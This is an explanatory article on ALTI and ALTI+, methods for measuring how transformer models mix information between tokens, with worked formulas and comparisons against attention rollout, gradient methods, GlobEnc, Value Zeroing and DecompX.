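# ALTI: measuring how transformers mix information between tokens

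## How ALTI measures the influence of one token on another

ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) estimates how much each word of a text contributes to what a transformer computes from it. The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI and applied it to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three models from 2018 and 2019 that researchers commonly used at the time to classify sentences. When such a model labels a restaurant review negative, ALTI assigns each word a share of the contribution, and the shares add up to one. A reader can then check whether the largest shares belong to relevant words, such as "stomach aches", or to irrelevant ones.

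Within each layer of the model, ALTI splits the output for each token into parts that came from different tokens and scores each part. It then multiplies the scores across all the layers to trace the output back to the original text. ALTI introduces the scoring rule but takes the splitting and multiplying methods from earlier work.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Its layers, of which the standard version of BERT has twelve, then update these vectors in sequence. A token's vector at a given layer is called its token representation. The representation of "bank" starts with no information about the neighbouring words, but after a few layers it includes information from words such as "river" or "loan". ALTI is designed to measure this process, which is called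 context mixing.

Context mixing happens in a component called multi-head attention. Each attention head multiplies every token representation by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector for each token. To update token i, the head compares the query of token i with the key of every token j and converts the results into attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one. It then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. BERT-base runs twelve heads in parallel in each layer, and another learned matrix brings their outputs back to full size and sums them.

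Two more operations, a residual connection and layer normalization, complete the attention block. The residual connection adds the token's old representation to the output of the attention heads, so the layer amends the representation instead of replacing it. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, rescales each component by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, but ALTI leaves this step out. BERT normalizes after each residual addition, whereas modern models normalize before each block, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The formulas below follow BERT's order.

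BERT is an encoder, a transformer in which every token can draw on all the others. A decoder, the type used in GPT models, produces text one token at a time, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The classic translation model uses an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to produce the translation, with additional attention heads that let the decoder draw on the encoder's output. The original ALTI paper covers only encoders.

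### What an attention weight leaves out

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by an attention weight and adds up the results, so a token with a large weight but a very short value vector contributes almost nothing. Attention weights are easy to extract and look like percentages, and many studies of BERT have used them alone to measure how much each token matters.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that BERT does this routinely. BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each passage. Earlier researchers had noticed that this token receives very large attention weights, but that changing those weights did not affect the model's predictions of masked words. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through BERT and measured both the attention weights and the lengths of the transformed value vectors. For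 the separator, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. The product of the two was also small, which explains why the weights had so little effect.

Newer models behave similarly, but the token that takes the attention, called an attention sink, is usually the first token instead of a separator. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families and found that the first token's value vector is 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied models that process images. In most of the model families it covers, sinks among the image tokens took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16%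 of the length of the output vector. In some layers of Gemma 4, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them turned the output in a very different direction. Ignoring all sinks would therefore be a mistake, and the vectors have to be measured.

Attention weights also leave out the residual connection, which carries a token's old representation to the output without passing through any head. In BERT, most of the output comes through this connection. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) defines a mixing ratio, which is the length of the vector that other tokens contribute to an output, divided by the sum of that length and the length of the vector that the token itself contributes. Calculated from attention weights alone, the ratio averages 97% in BERT-base. When it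 is calculated from vector lengths and includes the residual connection and layer normalization, the average falls to 19%, and for RoBERTa-base it is 16%. The values in BERT-base range from about 1% to 61%, so no single factor could correct the attention weights.

### One vector for each token

Kobayashi and colleagues calculated these figures by rewriting the whole attention block as a sum with one vector per input token. ALTI uses this decomposition unchanged.

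Let x_j be the representation of token j as it enters the layer, and y_i the attention block's output for token i. A_ij^h is the attention weight that head h places on token j when it updates token i, W_V^h is that head's value matrix, and W_O^h is the head's portion of the output matrix. Leaving aside a constant in the value vectors, the combined result of all the heads is

x̂_i = Σ_j Σ_h W_O^h A_ij^h W_V^h x_j + b_O

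where b_O is a learned constant, or bias. The order of addition is free, so the formula first sums over heads for each token. This gathers everything that token j sends to token i into one vector. The residual connection then adds x_i, which simply joins the vector of token i itself.

Layer normalization is the awkward step, because it divides by the standard deviation of the *whole* sum. Everything else in it is linear. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned factors amounts to multiplication by a fixed matrix L, so that for any vector u

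LN(u) = (1/σ(u)) L u + β

with σ(u) the standard deviation of the components of u, and β another learned constant. Once the model has run, σ is just a known number, and the multiplication can apply to each token's vector separately. The output becomes

y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + (1/σ) L b_O + β

and the transformed vectors in it are

T_i(x_j) = (1/σ) L Σ_h W_O^h A_ij^h W_V^h x_j, for j ≠ i

T_i(x_i) = (1/σ) L (Σ_h W_O^h A_ii^h W_V^h x_i + x_i)

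T_i(x_j) is the part of y_i that comes from token j. The two bias terms at the end of the formula for y_i do not belong to any token.

For any given run of the model, the transformed vectors and the biases add up to y_i exactly. However, the formula treats the attention weights and σ as constants, although the model computes both from the tokens. If someone removed token j, the remaining weights would rise to add up to one again and σ would shift, which would change the transformed vectors of all the other tokens. The decomposition therefore does not predict the effect of removing a token.

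Other work makes the same point. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) shows that the attention output's exact response to a small change in one token includes an additional term for the change in the attention weights. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) warns that deleting a token's representation from a layer's input also changes the queries and keys, so the comparison is with a different attention pattern. Its own method therefore sets only the value vector to zero. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden froze the attention weights, the normalization and the nonlinear parts of the feed-forward networks in models such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each model then became a purely linear calculation that reproduced the real output with a relative error of about one in a million, but it worked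 only for the exact input at which Golden had frozen the values and failed for nearby inputs.

### From vectors to contributions

To turn each transformed vector into a score, Kobayashi and colleagues took its Euclidean norm, or length. Ferrando and colleagues raised two objections to this.

One problem is that length ignores direction. A vector that points away from y_i subtracts from the output, yet it scores as high as an equally long vector that points towards y_i. This matters because the transformed vectors point in many different directions. Ferrando and colleagues checked 500 samples from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and found that these vectors spread out much more widely than the token representations, which tend to point roughly the same way. In the first layers, the directions of the transformed vectors were almost random.

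Later evidence supports considering the direction of vectors as well as their length. The first-token value vectors that Mudarisov and colleagues measured are short and point slightly *against* those of the other tokens. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone (2026) compared several scores on four models of seven to eight billion parameters. They blanked out the value vectors that each score ranked highest or lowest and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. Attention weights were the worst at identifying important tokens, weights multiplied by vector length did better, and a score that also included direction did best. The experiment examined attention heads without the residual connection, and its main comparison excluded the sinks, so it supports ALTI's reasoning about direction more than ALTI's particular formula.

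The other objection is that squaring exaggerates outlier dimensions, the few vector components that in many transformers take on values far larger than the rest. In a vector with 99 components of size 1 and one of size 30, the large one makes up 90% of the sum of squares but only 23% of the sum of absolute values. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), which Ferrando and colleagues cite here, found that such "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of similarity between representations and respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the text. How far this applies today depends on the model. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted vectors that represent negation from several models. Outlier dimensions dominated the length of these vectors in Gemma models, while in Qwen and Llama the largest dimension accounted for at most 3.8%.

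ALTI answers both objections by measuring how close each transformed vector lies to the output:

d_ij = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁

The subscript 1 denotes the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between components, which involves no squaring. The contribution of token j to token i is then

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ij) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d_ik)

The numerator measures how much closer the transformed vector is to the output y_i than the zero vector is, since ‖y_i‖₁ is the distance between y_i and the zero vector. If the transformed vector is no closer, its contribution is zero. The division makes the contributions to each token i add up to one.

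Suppose, for example, that three tokens supply the transformed vectors (4, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, −1), and that there are no biases. The output is their sum, (4, 3), and its Manhattan length is 7.

| Transformed vector | Distance to (4, 3) | 7 minus distance, at least 0 | ALTI contribution | Euclidean norm | Share by norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 1 | 6 | 0.6 | 4.47 | 0.47 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.83 | 0.30 |
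| (−2, −1) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 | 0.23 |

The third token partly cancels the other two; without it, the output would have been (6, 4). Scoring by norm still assigns it almost a quarter of the output. ALTI assigns it zero, which better describes what the output is made of but makes a token with a strong opposing influence look the same as one with no influence. Cunningham and Cirone preserve this distinction by keeping the sign. Their score is each vector's dot product with the output, divided by the output's squared length. For the three vectors above, the scores are 0.88, 0.56 and −0.44, which also add up to one.

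Scoring by closeness also means that a transformed vector scores highest when it equals y_i, and overshooting lowers its score even if the other tokens cancel the excess. For example, a vector equal to 2y_i, here (8, 6), points in the same direction as the output, but its distance from the output is 7, so its contribution is zero. In an extreme case, where two tokens supply 3y_i and −2y_i, both scores are zero and the formula divides by zero.

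A smaller problem is that ALTI assigns no contribution to the biases, even though they are part of y_i and so affect every distance. The tokens' contributions add up to one no matter how much of the output comes from the biases.

### From one layer to the whole model

The contributions within one layer form a square matrix C, in which row i lists how much each token contributed to token i. In the first layer, these contributions come directly from the tokens of the original input. By the sixth layer, the representation at the position of "bank" is a blend of many tokens, so a contribution from that position is a contribution from the blend. Attributions are the shares of the original input tokens, so computing them requires tracing the blends back through the earlier layers.

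To track influence across layers, ALTI uses the procedure from attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for attention weights in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). They treated the model as a graph, with a node for each token at each layer and lines between neighbouring layers. Each line's weight represents the proportion of information that passes along it. The amount of an input token that reaches a node in a higher layer is found by multiplying the weights along each path between them and adding the results for all paths. Multiplying the layers' matrices together performs this calculation.

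Rollout's matrices come from attention weights averaged over the heads. To represent the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema added the identity matrix I, which passes every token to itself, and rescaled:

Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Rollout thus assumes that half of every output comes from attention and half from the residual connection, in every layer and for every token, regardless of the lengths of the vectors. Under this assumption, BERT-base would draw 49% of each attention block's output from other tokens, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured 19%. If we treat these two averages as fixed shares, the path that stays in a token's own position through all twelve layers contributes about 8% of the final representation by the measured figure, and 0.03% by rollout's.

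Abnar and Zuidema advised caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. They added that in a decoder, where later tokens are hidden, rollout is biased towards the beginning of the text and needs a further correction. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) similarly limits what rollout can show, treating it as a description of how attention spreads influence and explicitly not of how representations develop.

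ALTI keeps the multiplication and replaces the matrices. In place of Â it uses the contributions measured in each layer, so the division between a token's own representation and the rest can differ for every token and every layer:

R = C^L · … · C^2 · C^1

L is the number of layers, and each row of R gives the attributions for one final representation. Consider a text of two tokens and a model of two layers, with

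C^1 = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]]

C^2 = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]]

In the second layer, the first token takes half of its representation from its own position and half from the second token's. The representation at its own position was already 0.4 second token, and the one it takes in from the other position was 0.8 second token. The first row of R is therefore

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the first token

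0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 for the second token

The second token contributes more than the first to the first token's final representation, which neither C^1 nor C^2 shows alone. The second row of R is (0.24, 0.76). Each row of R sums to one because the rows of C^1 and C^2 do.

Like rollout, ALTI multiplies the layers' matrices together, which assumes that a layer draws equally on everything mixed into a representation. If half of a layer's output comes from a representation that mixes several tokens, the product attributes to that output half of each token's contribution to the mix. But an attention head may pick up only whether a noun is singular or plural and leave behind nearly everything else that earlier layers stored in the same vector, and the matrices can't record that difference.

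The row of R to read depends on the task. BERT's input format puts a special classification token at the start of every text, and the classifier uses that token's final representation, so the token's row gives the attributions for a sentiment label. Ferrando and colleagues also tested BERT on sentences with the verb masked out, where the model had to predict whether the missing verb was singular or plural. For this task they read the row of the mask token, because the model makes its prediction from that position.

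## How ALTI compares with attention rollout, gradients and later methods

Nobody knows the true attributions for a model such as BERT, so researchers test attribution methods indirectly. They usually remove the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's prediction changes. In 2022, ALTI beat attention rollout and the common gradient methods on these tests. DecompX, a 2023 method that covers more of the model, beat ALTI by a wide margin.

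### Measuring faithfulness by deletion

Deletion tests try to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually used. Ferrando and colleagues used two metrics. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the probability of the predicted label when the top-ranked tokens are gone, and sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain:

Comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ_k [f(x) − f(x without its top k%)]

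Sufficiency = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σ_k [f(x) − f(top k% of x alone)]

Here f(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the text x, k takes each value in the set B = {0, 5, 10, 20, 50}, and |B| is the number of values in B. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a review is negative. If deleting the top tenth of the tokens cuts this to 40%, those tokens were necessary, and comprehensiveness is high. If the same tokens alone still produce 90%, they were nearly sufficient, and the sufficiency score is low, which is better. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still uses both metrics.

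A sentence with half its words missing is unlike the model's training data, so the probability may fall because the text is broken rather than because the missing words mattered. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that this favours attribution methods that also alter the input, and their comparison includes none of these. A good score also may not mean that an attribution is useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which deals with image models, found that deletion and two other faithfulness metrics poorly predicted how useful attributions were in practice.

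### Gradient methods

A gradient measures how much the model's output would change if one component of a token's input vector changed slightly. The simplest gradient method takes the Euclidean norm of a token's gradients across all components. Gradient times input first multiplies each gradient by its component, so a steep gradient on a tiny component counts for little.

Both methods look only at the immediate surroundings of the actual input. When a model is already certain of its answer, small changes may have almost no effect, even changes to the words that made it certain. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from an uninformative baseline b and averaging the gradients at m points on the straight line from b to the real input x:

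IG_jk = (x_jk − b_jk) · (1/m) Σ_c ∂f/∂x_jk, with the gradient taken at b + (c/m)(x − b)

The subscripts denote component k of token j, and c runs from 1 to m. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 points and a baseline of mask tokens. They combined each token's components into one score by taking their Euclidean (l2) norm or their mean.

The choice of baseline may have weakened the results for integrated gradients. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines on its own datasets, and the mask baseline did worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A baseline of zeros was the most reliable.

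### The 2022 results

Ferrando and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full film reviews), Yelp (reviews of businesses) and the masked-verb sentences from Wikipedia, which test subject-verb agreement. They compared ALTI with rollout, the gradient methods and a closely related method from *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022). The table lists the results for BERT, with comprehensiveness (higher is better) before the slash and sufficiency (lower is better) after it.

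| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Gradient norm | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| Gradient times input (l2) | 0.199 / 0.080 | 0.197 / 0.056 | 0.081 / 0.104 | 0.279 / 0.149 |
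| Integrated gradients (l2) | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Integrated gradients (mean) | 0.211 / 0.112 | 0.179 / 0.063 | 0.106 / 0.022 | 0.317 / 0.174 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

Across 24 comparisons, covering three models, four datasets and two metrics, ALTI had the best score in 23 and tied with integrated gradients (mean) in the other, sufficiency for BERT on Yelp. Some wins were narrow. For example, ALTI scored 0.382 on comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on subject-verb agreement, and integrated gradients (l2) scored 0.372.

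Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI outperformed integrated gradients (l2) by an average of 58% in comprehensiveness and 38% in sufficiency. These figures match the average of the four BERT results alone. Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average gains are about 39% and 36%. The 58% also depends heavily on Yelp, where ALTI's comprehensiveness was more than double that of integrated gradients. The paper reports ALTI's comprehensiveness score on Yelp as 0.255 in the main comparison but 0.221 in a later table, without explaining the difference. The lower score would still be the best on Yelp, but it would reduce the average BERT gain from 58% to about 51%.

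Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether ALTI gives similar attributions for models that behave alike. They trained ten BERT models on SST-2, differing only in their random starting weights, and compared every pair. For each pair, they measured how much the top quarter of tokens overlapped and how closely the rankings of all tokens correlated. ALTI was more consistent than the gradient methods on both measures. However, two models can reach the same label by relying on different words, and a faithful method should then give different attributions. A method that ignored the model and ranked words by length would also be perfectly consistent. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for ALTI than the deletion tests.

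### Which part of ALTI makes the difference

ALTI scores distance instead of length, and uses the Manhattan (l1) norm instead of the Euclidean (l2) norm. To separate the two effects, Ferrando and colleagues also tested ALTI with the l2 norm. All three methods multiply the layers' matrices in the same way. The table shows each method's comprehensiveness.

| Model and dataset | Length (l2) | Distance (l2) | Distance (l1), standard ALTI |
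|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.134 | 0.300 | 0.317 |
| BERT, subject-verb agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 | 0.372 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.269 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.133 | 0.203 | 0.266 |

For BERT, nearly all the improvement came from switching to distance, and the choice of norm hardly mattered. For RoBERTa on IMDB, using the l1 norm helped almost as much. Ferrando and colleagues suggest the norm matters less for BERT because its representations point in more varied directions than those of the other models.

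The length scores in this experiment may have been a weak baseline, because they included only the first of the two normalizations in each BERT layer. GlobEnc's results suggest that stopping there gives the least accurate scores.

### GlobEnc and the second normalization

After the attention block, a BERT layer passes y_i through the feed-forward network, adds the result to y_i through another residual connection, and normalizes the sum. GlobEnc starts from the same transformed vectors T_i(x_j) as ALTI and carries each one through this second normalization:

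x̃_ij = (1/σ₂) L₂ T_i(x_j)

L₂ subtracts the mean and applies the second normalization's learned factors, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of the sum that the model normalized, which includes the feed-forward network's output. GlobEnc otherwise omits that output because the network is nonlinear. The method then takes the Euclidean norm of each vector and multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does.

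Modarressi and colleagues judged faithfulness by rank correlation with gradient-times-input scores. On SST-2, rollout's correlation was −0.24, while vector lengths that included the residual connection reached 0.73. Adding the first normalization lowered that 0.73 to −0.21, and adding the second as well raised it to 0.77. This happens because the two normalizations counteract each other in the few dimensions where their learned factors are extreme, so a method that includes only the first measures a distortion that the second undoes.

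When Ferrando and colleagues added the second normalization to ALTI, however, their deletion test results barely changed. The two findings are compatible, because a few extreme dimensions distort Euclidean length far more than they distort ALTI's Manhattan distance. The studies also used different measures. Correlation with gradients rewards a method for resembling gradients, so a method more faithful than gradients would score lower for it. On the deletion tests, GlobEnc beat rollout on every BERT score but did much worse than ALTI.

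### Value Zeroing

ALTI and GlobEnc both leave out what the feed-forward network adds to each token. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduced Value Zeroing, which includes this contribution by rerunning the layer. To measure how much token i depends on token j, the method sets token j's value vector to zero in every head and keeps the attention weights unchanged. It then runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network and both normalizations, and takes the cosine distance between the new output for token i and the original. Repeating this for every j and every layer takes a lot of computation, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) lists the many runs as the method's main drawback.

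The tests used 2,138 examples from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one word determines which sentence is grammatical. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the cue word is "pictures", which requires "do" rather than "does". A good method should give the cue a high score when BERT fills in the mask correctly.

The first tests scored each layer separately, without rollout. Value Zeroing gave the cue words more weight than ALTI, GlobEnc and the other context-mixing scores did, while raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. Another test used small classifiers trained to tell from the mask token's representation whether the cue was singular or plural. Across the layers of the original BERT, the classifiers' success correlated at 0.65 with the weight that Value Zeroing gave the cue, and at −0.01 with the weight that ALTI gave it. The second result counts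 less against ALTI than it seems to, because the classifiers detect everything that has accumulated in a representation, including what earlier layers added, whereas ALTI's contributions for one layer cover only what arrives in that layer.

For the whole model, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* combined each method's layers with rollout and compared the result with a blank-out score, the fall in the correct word's probability after blanking out a single token. The rank correlations were low for every method:

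| Method, with rollout | Original BERT | BERT after training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object in *DecompX* that blanking out one token at a time misses the combined effect of several words. If either adjective is removed from "The movie was great and amusing", the other still conveys the positive sentiment, so both get low scores even though the model relies on them. Value Zeroing did poorly in their own deletion tests with RoBERTa, though they acknowledge that differences in set-up may have contributed. Their objection is fair for sentiment but weaker for BLiMP, where a single word determines the answer by design.

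### DecompX: carrying whole vectors through the model

Modarressi and colleagues developed DecompX because, they argue, ALTI and GlobEnc ignore the feed-forward network, leave out the classifier that produces the final label, and lose information by reducing each vector to a single number before combining the layers. They consider the last problem the most serious.

For example, suppose a representation after the first layer is (3, 3), the sum of (3, 0) from token A and (0, 3) from token B. An attention head in the second layer uses only the first component, so everything it passes on comes from A. ALTI records only that each token supplied half of the representation, so it attributes half of what the head passes on to B. DecompX keeps the two vectors separate and attributes everything to A.

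To do this for the whole model, DecompX writes every representation as a sum of vectors, one for each token of the original input:

x_i = Σ_k x_i←k

In the first layer these are the familiar transformed vectors. In each later layer, the attention heads act on every part separately:

z_i←k = Σ_h Σ_j W_O^h A_ij^h W_V^h x_j←k

The residual connection then adds x_i←k, and the normalization treats σ as a constant, as in ALTI. ALTI assigns biases to no token, but here they are divided among the tokens according to how strongly each token's vector aligns with the bias, whether it points the same way or the opposite way.

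DecompX has to approximate the feed-forward network because the network's activation function is nonlinear. It replaces the function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the actual input and output. If a component of 2 consists of 3 from token A and −1 from token B, and the function turns 2 into 1.95, the slope is 0.975 and the new parts are 2.925 and −0.975. The parts always add up to the true output, but so would other ways of dividing it. Modarressi and colleagues chose this one for its simplicity.

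Finally, the classifier processes each token's vector in the same way, which gives each token a positive or negative score for each label. The scores for a label add up to the model's score for it. ALTI cannot separate a token's effect on one label from its effect on another. In one example, BERT had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. ALTI and GlobEnc gave weight to the words "or bolted", which mattered for the label "contradiction" but not for the label BERT chose. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI does not explain individual labels, and later developed ALTI-Logit to link attributions to specific outputs.

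Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT with SST-2, two text-pair tasks (MNLI and QNLI) and a hate speech dataset (HateXplain). They replaced the top-ranked tokens with mask tokens instead of deleting them, because BERT was trained on text with many masks, so masked text should be closer to its training data. The table shows the average fall in the predicted label's probability, and a larger fall is better.

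| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without feed-forward networks | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

DecompX scored best on all four datasets. On SST-2, ALTI, integrated gradients and GlobEnc finished in the same order as in the 2022 tests, so ALTI's lead there does not depend on deleting words outright. But integrated gradients beat ALTI on MNLI and QNLI, the two tasks that use pairs of texts. The original ALTI paper did not test any tasks of this kind, and its claim that ALTI outperforms gradients does not extend to them.

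In the bottom row, DecompX without the classifier fell below ALTI on SST-2 and HateXplain, even though it still carried whole vectors through every layer, which complicates the argument about lost information. Much of its advantage on these datasets therefore comes from separating tokens that support the predicted label from those that oppose it, which ALTI cannot do. Masking supporting tokens lowers the label's probability, while masking opposing tokens raises it. The comparison is imperfect because, without the classifier, DecompX has to score its final vectors by Euclidean length, which had already done badly in the ALTI experiments. When Modarressi and colleagues compared DecompX with GlobEnc, which also uses Euclidean length, carrying whole vectors did better than multiplying matrices, even without the feed-forward networks, biases and classifier.

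DecompX did well on text but not on images. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) tested a version without biases on a vision transformer. On a deletion test where higher is better, it averaged 37.4 across four image datasets, against 36.6 for integrated gradients, 35.1 for rollout and 43.1 for raw attention weights. The best method scored 62.8. It was a gradient method that Mehri and colleagues had corrected by treating the attention weights and the normalization's divisor as constants, as ALTI's decomposition does. The weakness of ordinary gradients in the earlier comparisons may therefore have been partly fixable.

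### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few recent comparisons include ALTI in any form. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested ALTI-Logit but not rollout or the original ALTI. They left those out on the grounds that earlier studies had found such methods inferior and that the methods do not usually explain a specific prediction. ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 but did worse than AttnLRP on Llama 3. AttnLRP passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each step.

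Rollout remains a common baseline despite its poor results in 2022. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names rollout and relevance propagation, the family that includes AttnLRP, as the two standard attribution methods for transformers. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) compares its methods with rollout, integrated gradients and several others, but does not list ALTI among them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses Information Flow Routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) to represent context-mixing methods in its tests of attention heads and neurons in Llama 3.1.

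Rollout also does better in some newer settings than expected from its results on BERT. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared attribution methods on models that answer questions about images, using a score that rises when the parts of the input a method ranks highest are enough to restore the prediction. On correctly answered questions from one benchmark, rollout scored 0.541, Information Flow Routes 0.542, AttnLRP 0.560 and the paper's own method 0.603.

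## ALTI+: source contributions and hallucinations in machine translation

The original ALTI covers only encoders such as BERT, which take a single text as input. A translation model with an encoder and a decoder uses both the source sentence and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already produced. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) extended ALTI to cover both texts in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* and named the result ALTI+. A decoder that relies too much on its prefix can produce fluent English unrelated to the German source, which researchers call a hallucination. Later studies tested whether a low source contribution reliably indicates hallucination.

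### Tracing two inputs

Each decoder layer has two attention blocks. Self-attention mixes the representations of the prefix tokens. Cross-attention then adds information from the encoder's outputs, one vector per source token, while its residual connection carries the self-attention result forward. ALTI+ applies ALTI's decomposition and contribution formula to each block. In the cross-attention block, it assigns a contribution to each encoder output and to the residual, and these contributions sum to one.

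Self-attention has already mixed the prefix tokens in the residual, so ALTI+ divides the residual's contribution among them according to their contributions in the self-attention block. If the residual contributes 0.6 of the output and one prefix token contributes half of the residual, that token contributes 0.3 of the output. Like ALTI, ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks.

The encoder outputs are blends as well, so ALTI+ multiplies their contributions by the encoder's own attribution matrix, E, which ordinary ALTI provides. It also has to account for the source information that lower decoder layers have already mixed into the prefix representations. Let U^l be the matrix of contributions from the encoder outputs in decoder layer l, and V^l the matrix of contributions from the prefix. The attributions to the source tokens build up layer by layer:

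R_source^1 = U^1 · E

R_source^l = U^l · E + V^l · R_source^(l−1)

The attributions to the prefix tokens are a plain product over the L decoder layers:

R_prefix = V^L · … · V^1

The source contribution of a translated token is the sum of its row in the final R_source.

The simplest case is the first word of a translation, when the prefix contains only a marker for the start of the sentence. Suppose the decoder has two layers, and the source supplies 0.3 of the output in the first and 0.4 in the second. The second layer takes the other 0.6 from the representation below it, and 0.3 of that representation came from the source:

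0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 for the source

0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for the prefix

The calculation does not need the encoder's matrix E, because each row of E adds up to one. E determines how the 0.58 is divided among the source tokens but cannot change the total. The total does depend on the number of decoder layers. If every layer took only 0.1 from the source, the source contribution would reach 0.47 after six layers and 0.72 after twelve. The same score can therefore mean different things in different models, so anyone who uses source contribution to flag bad translations has to set a separate threshold for each model.

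### Findings from 2022

Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to a six-layer German-English model that they trained themselves and to M2M, a multilingual model that covers 100 languages. They first checked whether the cross-attention contributions match words as people do. Annotators had linked the corresponding words in 508 German-English sentence pairs, marking some links as sure and others as merely possible. The alignment error rate compares a method's links, A, with the sure links, S, and with the possible links, P, which include the sure ones:

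AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

In the fifth layer, the error was 47.7% for raw attention weights, 41.4% for the lengths of the transformed vectors and 38.8% for ALTI+ contributions. ALTI-Logit later reached a lower error. The test covers contributions in a single layer, not attributions traced through the whole model. Ferrando and colleagues also point out that it measures agreement with people, which is not the same as faithfulness. A model may draw on a different source word from the one a human translator would choose.

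Attention weights do badly here partly because much of the attention goes to the end-of-sentence token. Like BERT's separator, this token has value vectors close to zero, and ALTI+ assigns it almost no contribution. In nearly every layer, the more attention it received, the more of the output came from the residual, and so from the prefix. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the model skips the source by attending to this token when the next token depends mainly on the prefix, for example when the next token completes a word.

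M2M's source contributions were similar for translation between English and either French or Spanish. They were much lower for translation from English into Zulu and Xhosa, two languages with little training data. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the model tends to use the source less when its prefix is in a language that was rare in its training data, though they call for more research. Word structure could also explain some of the gap. Zulu and Xhosa have long words, which models split into many tokens, and the later tokens of a word depend on the earlier ones even in a good translation.

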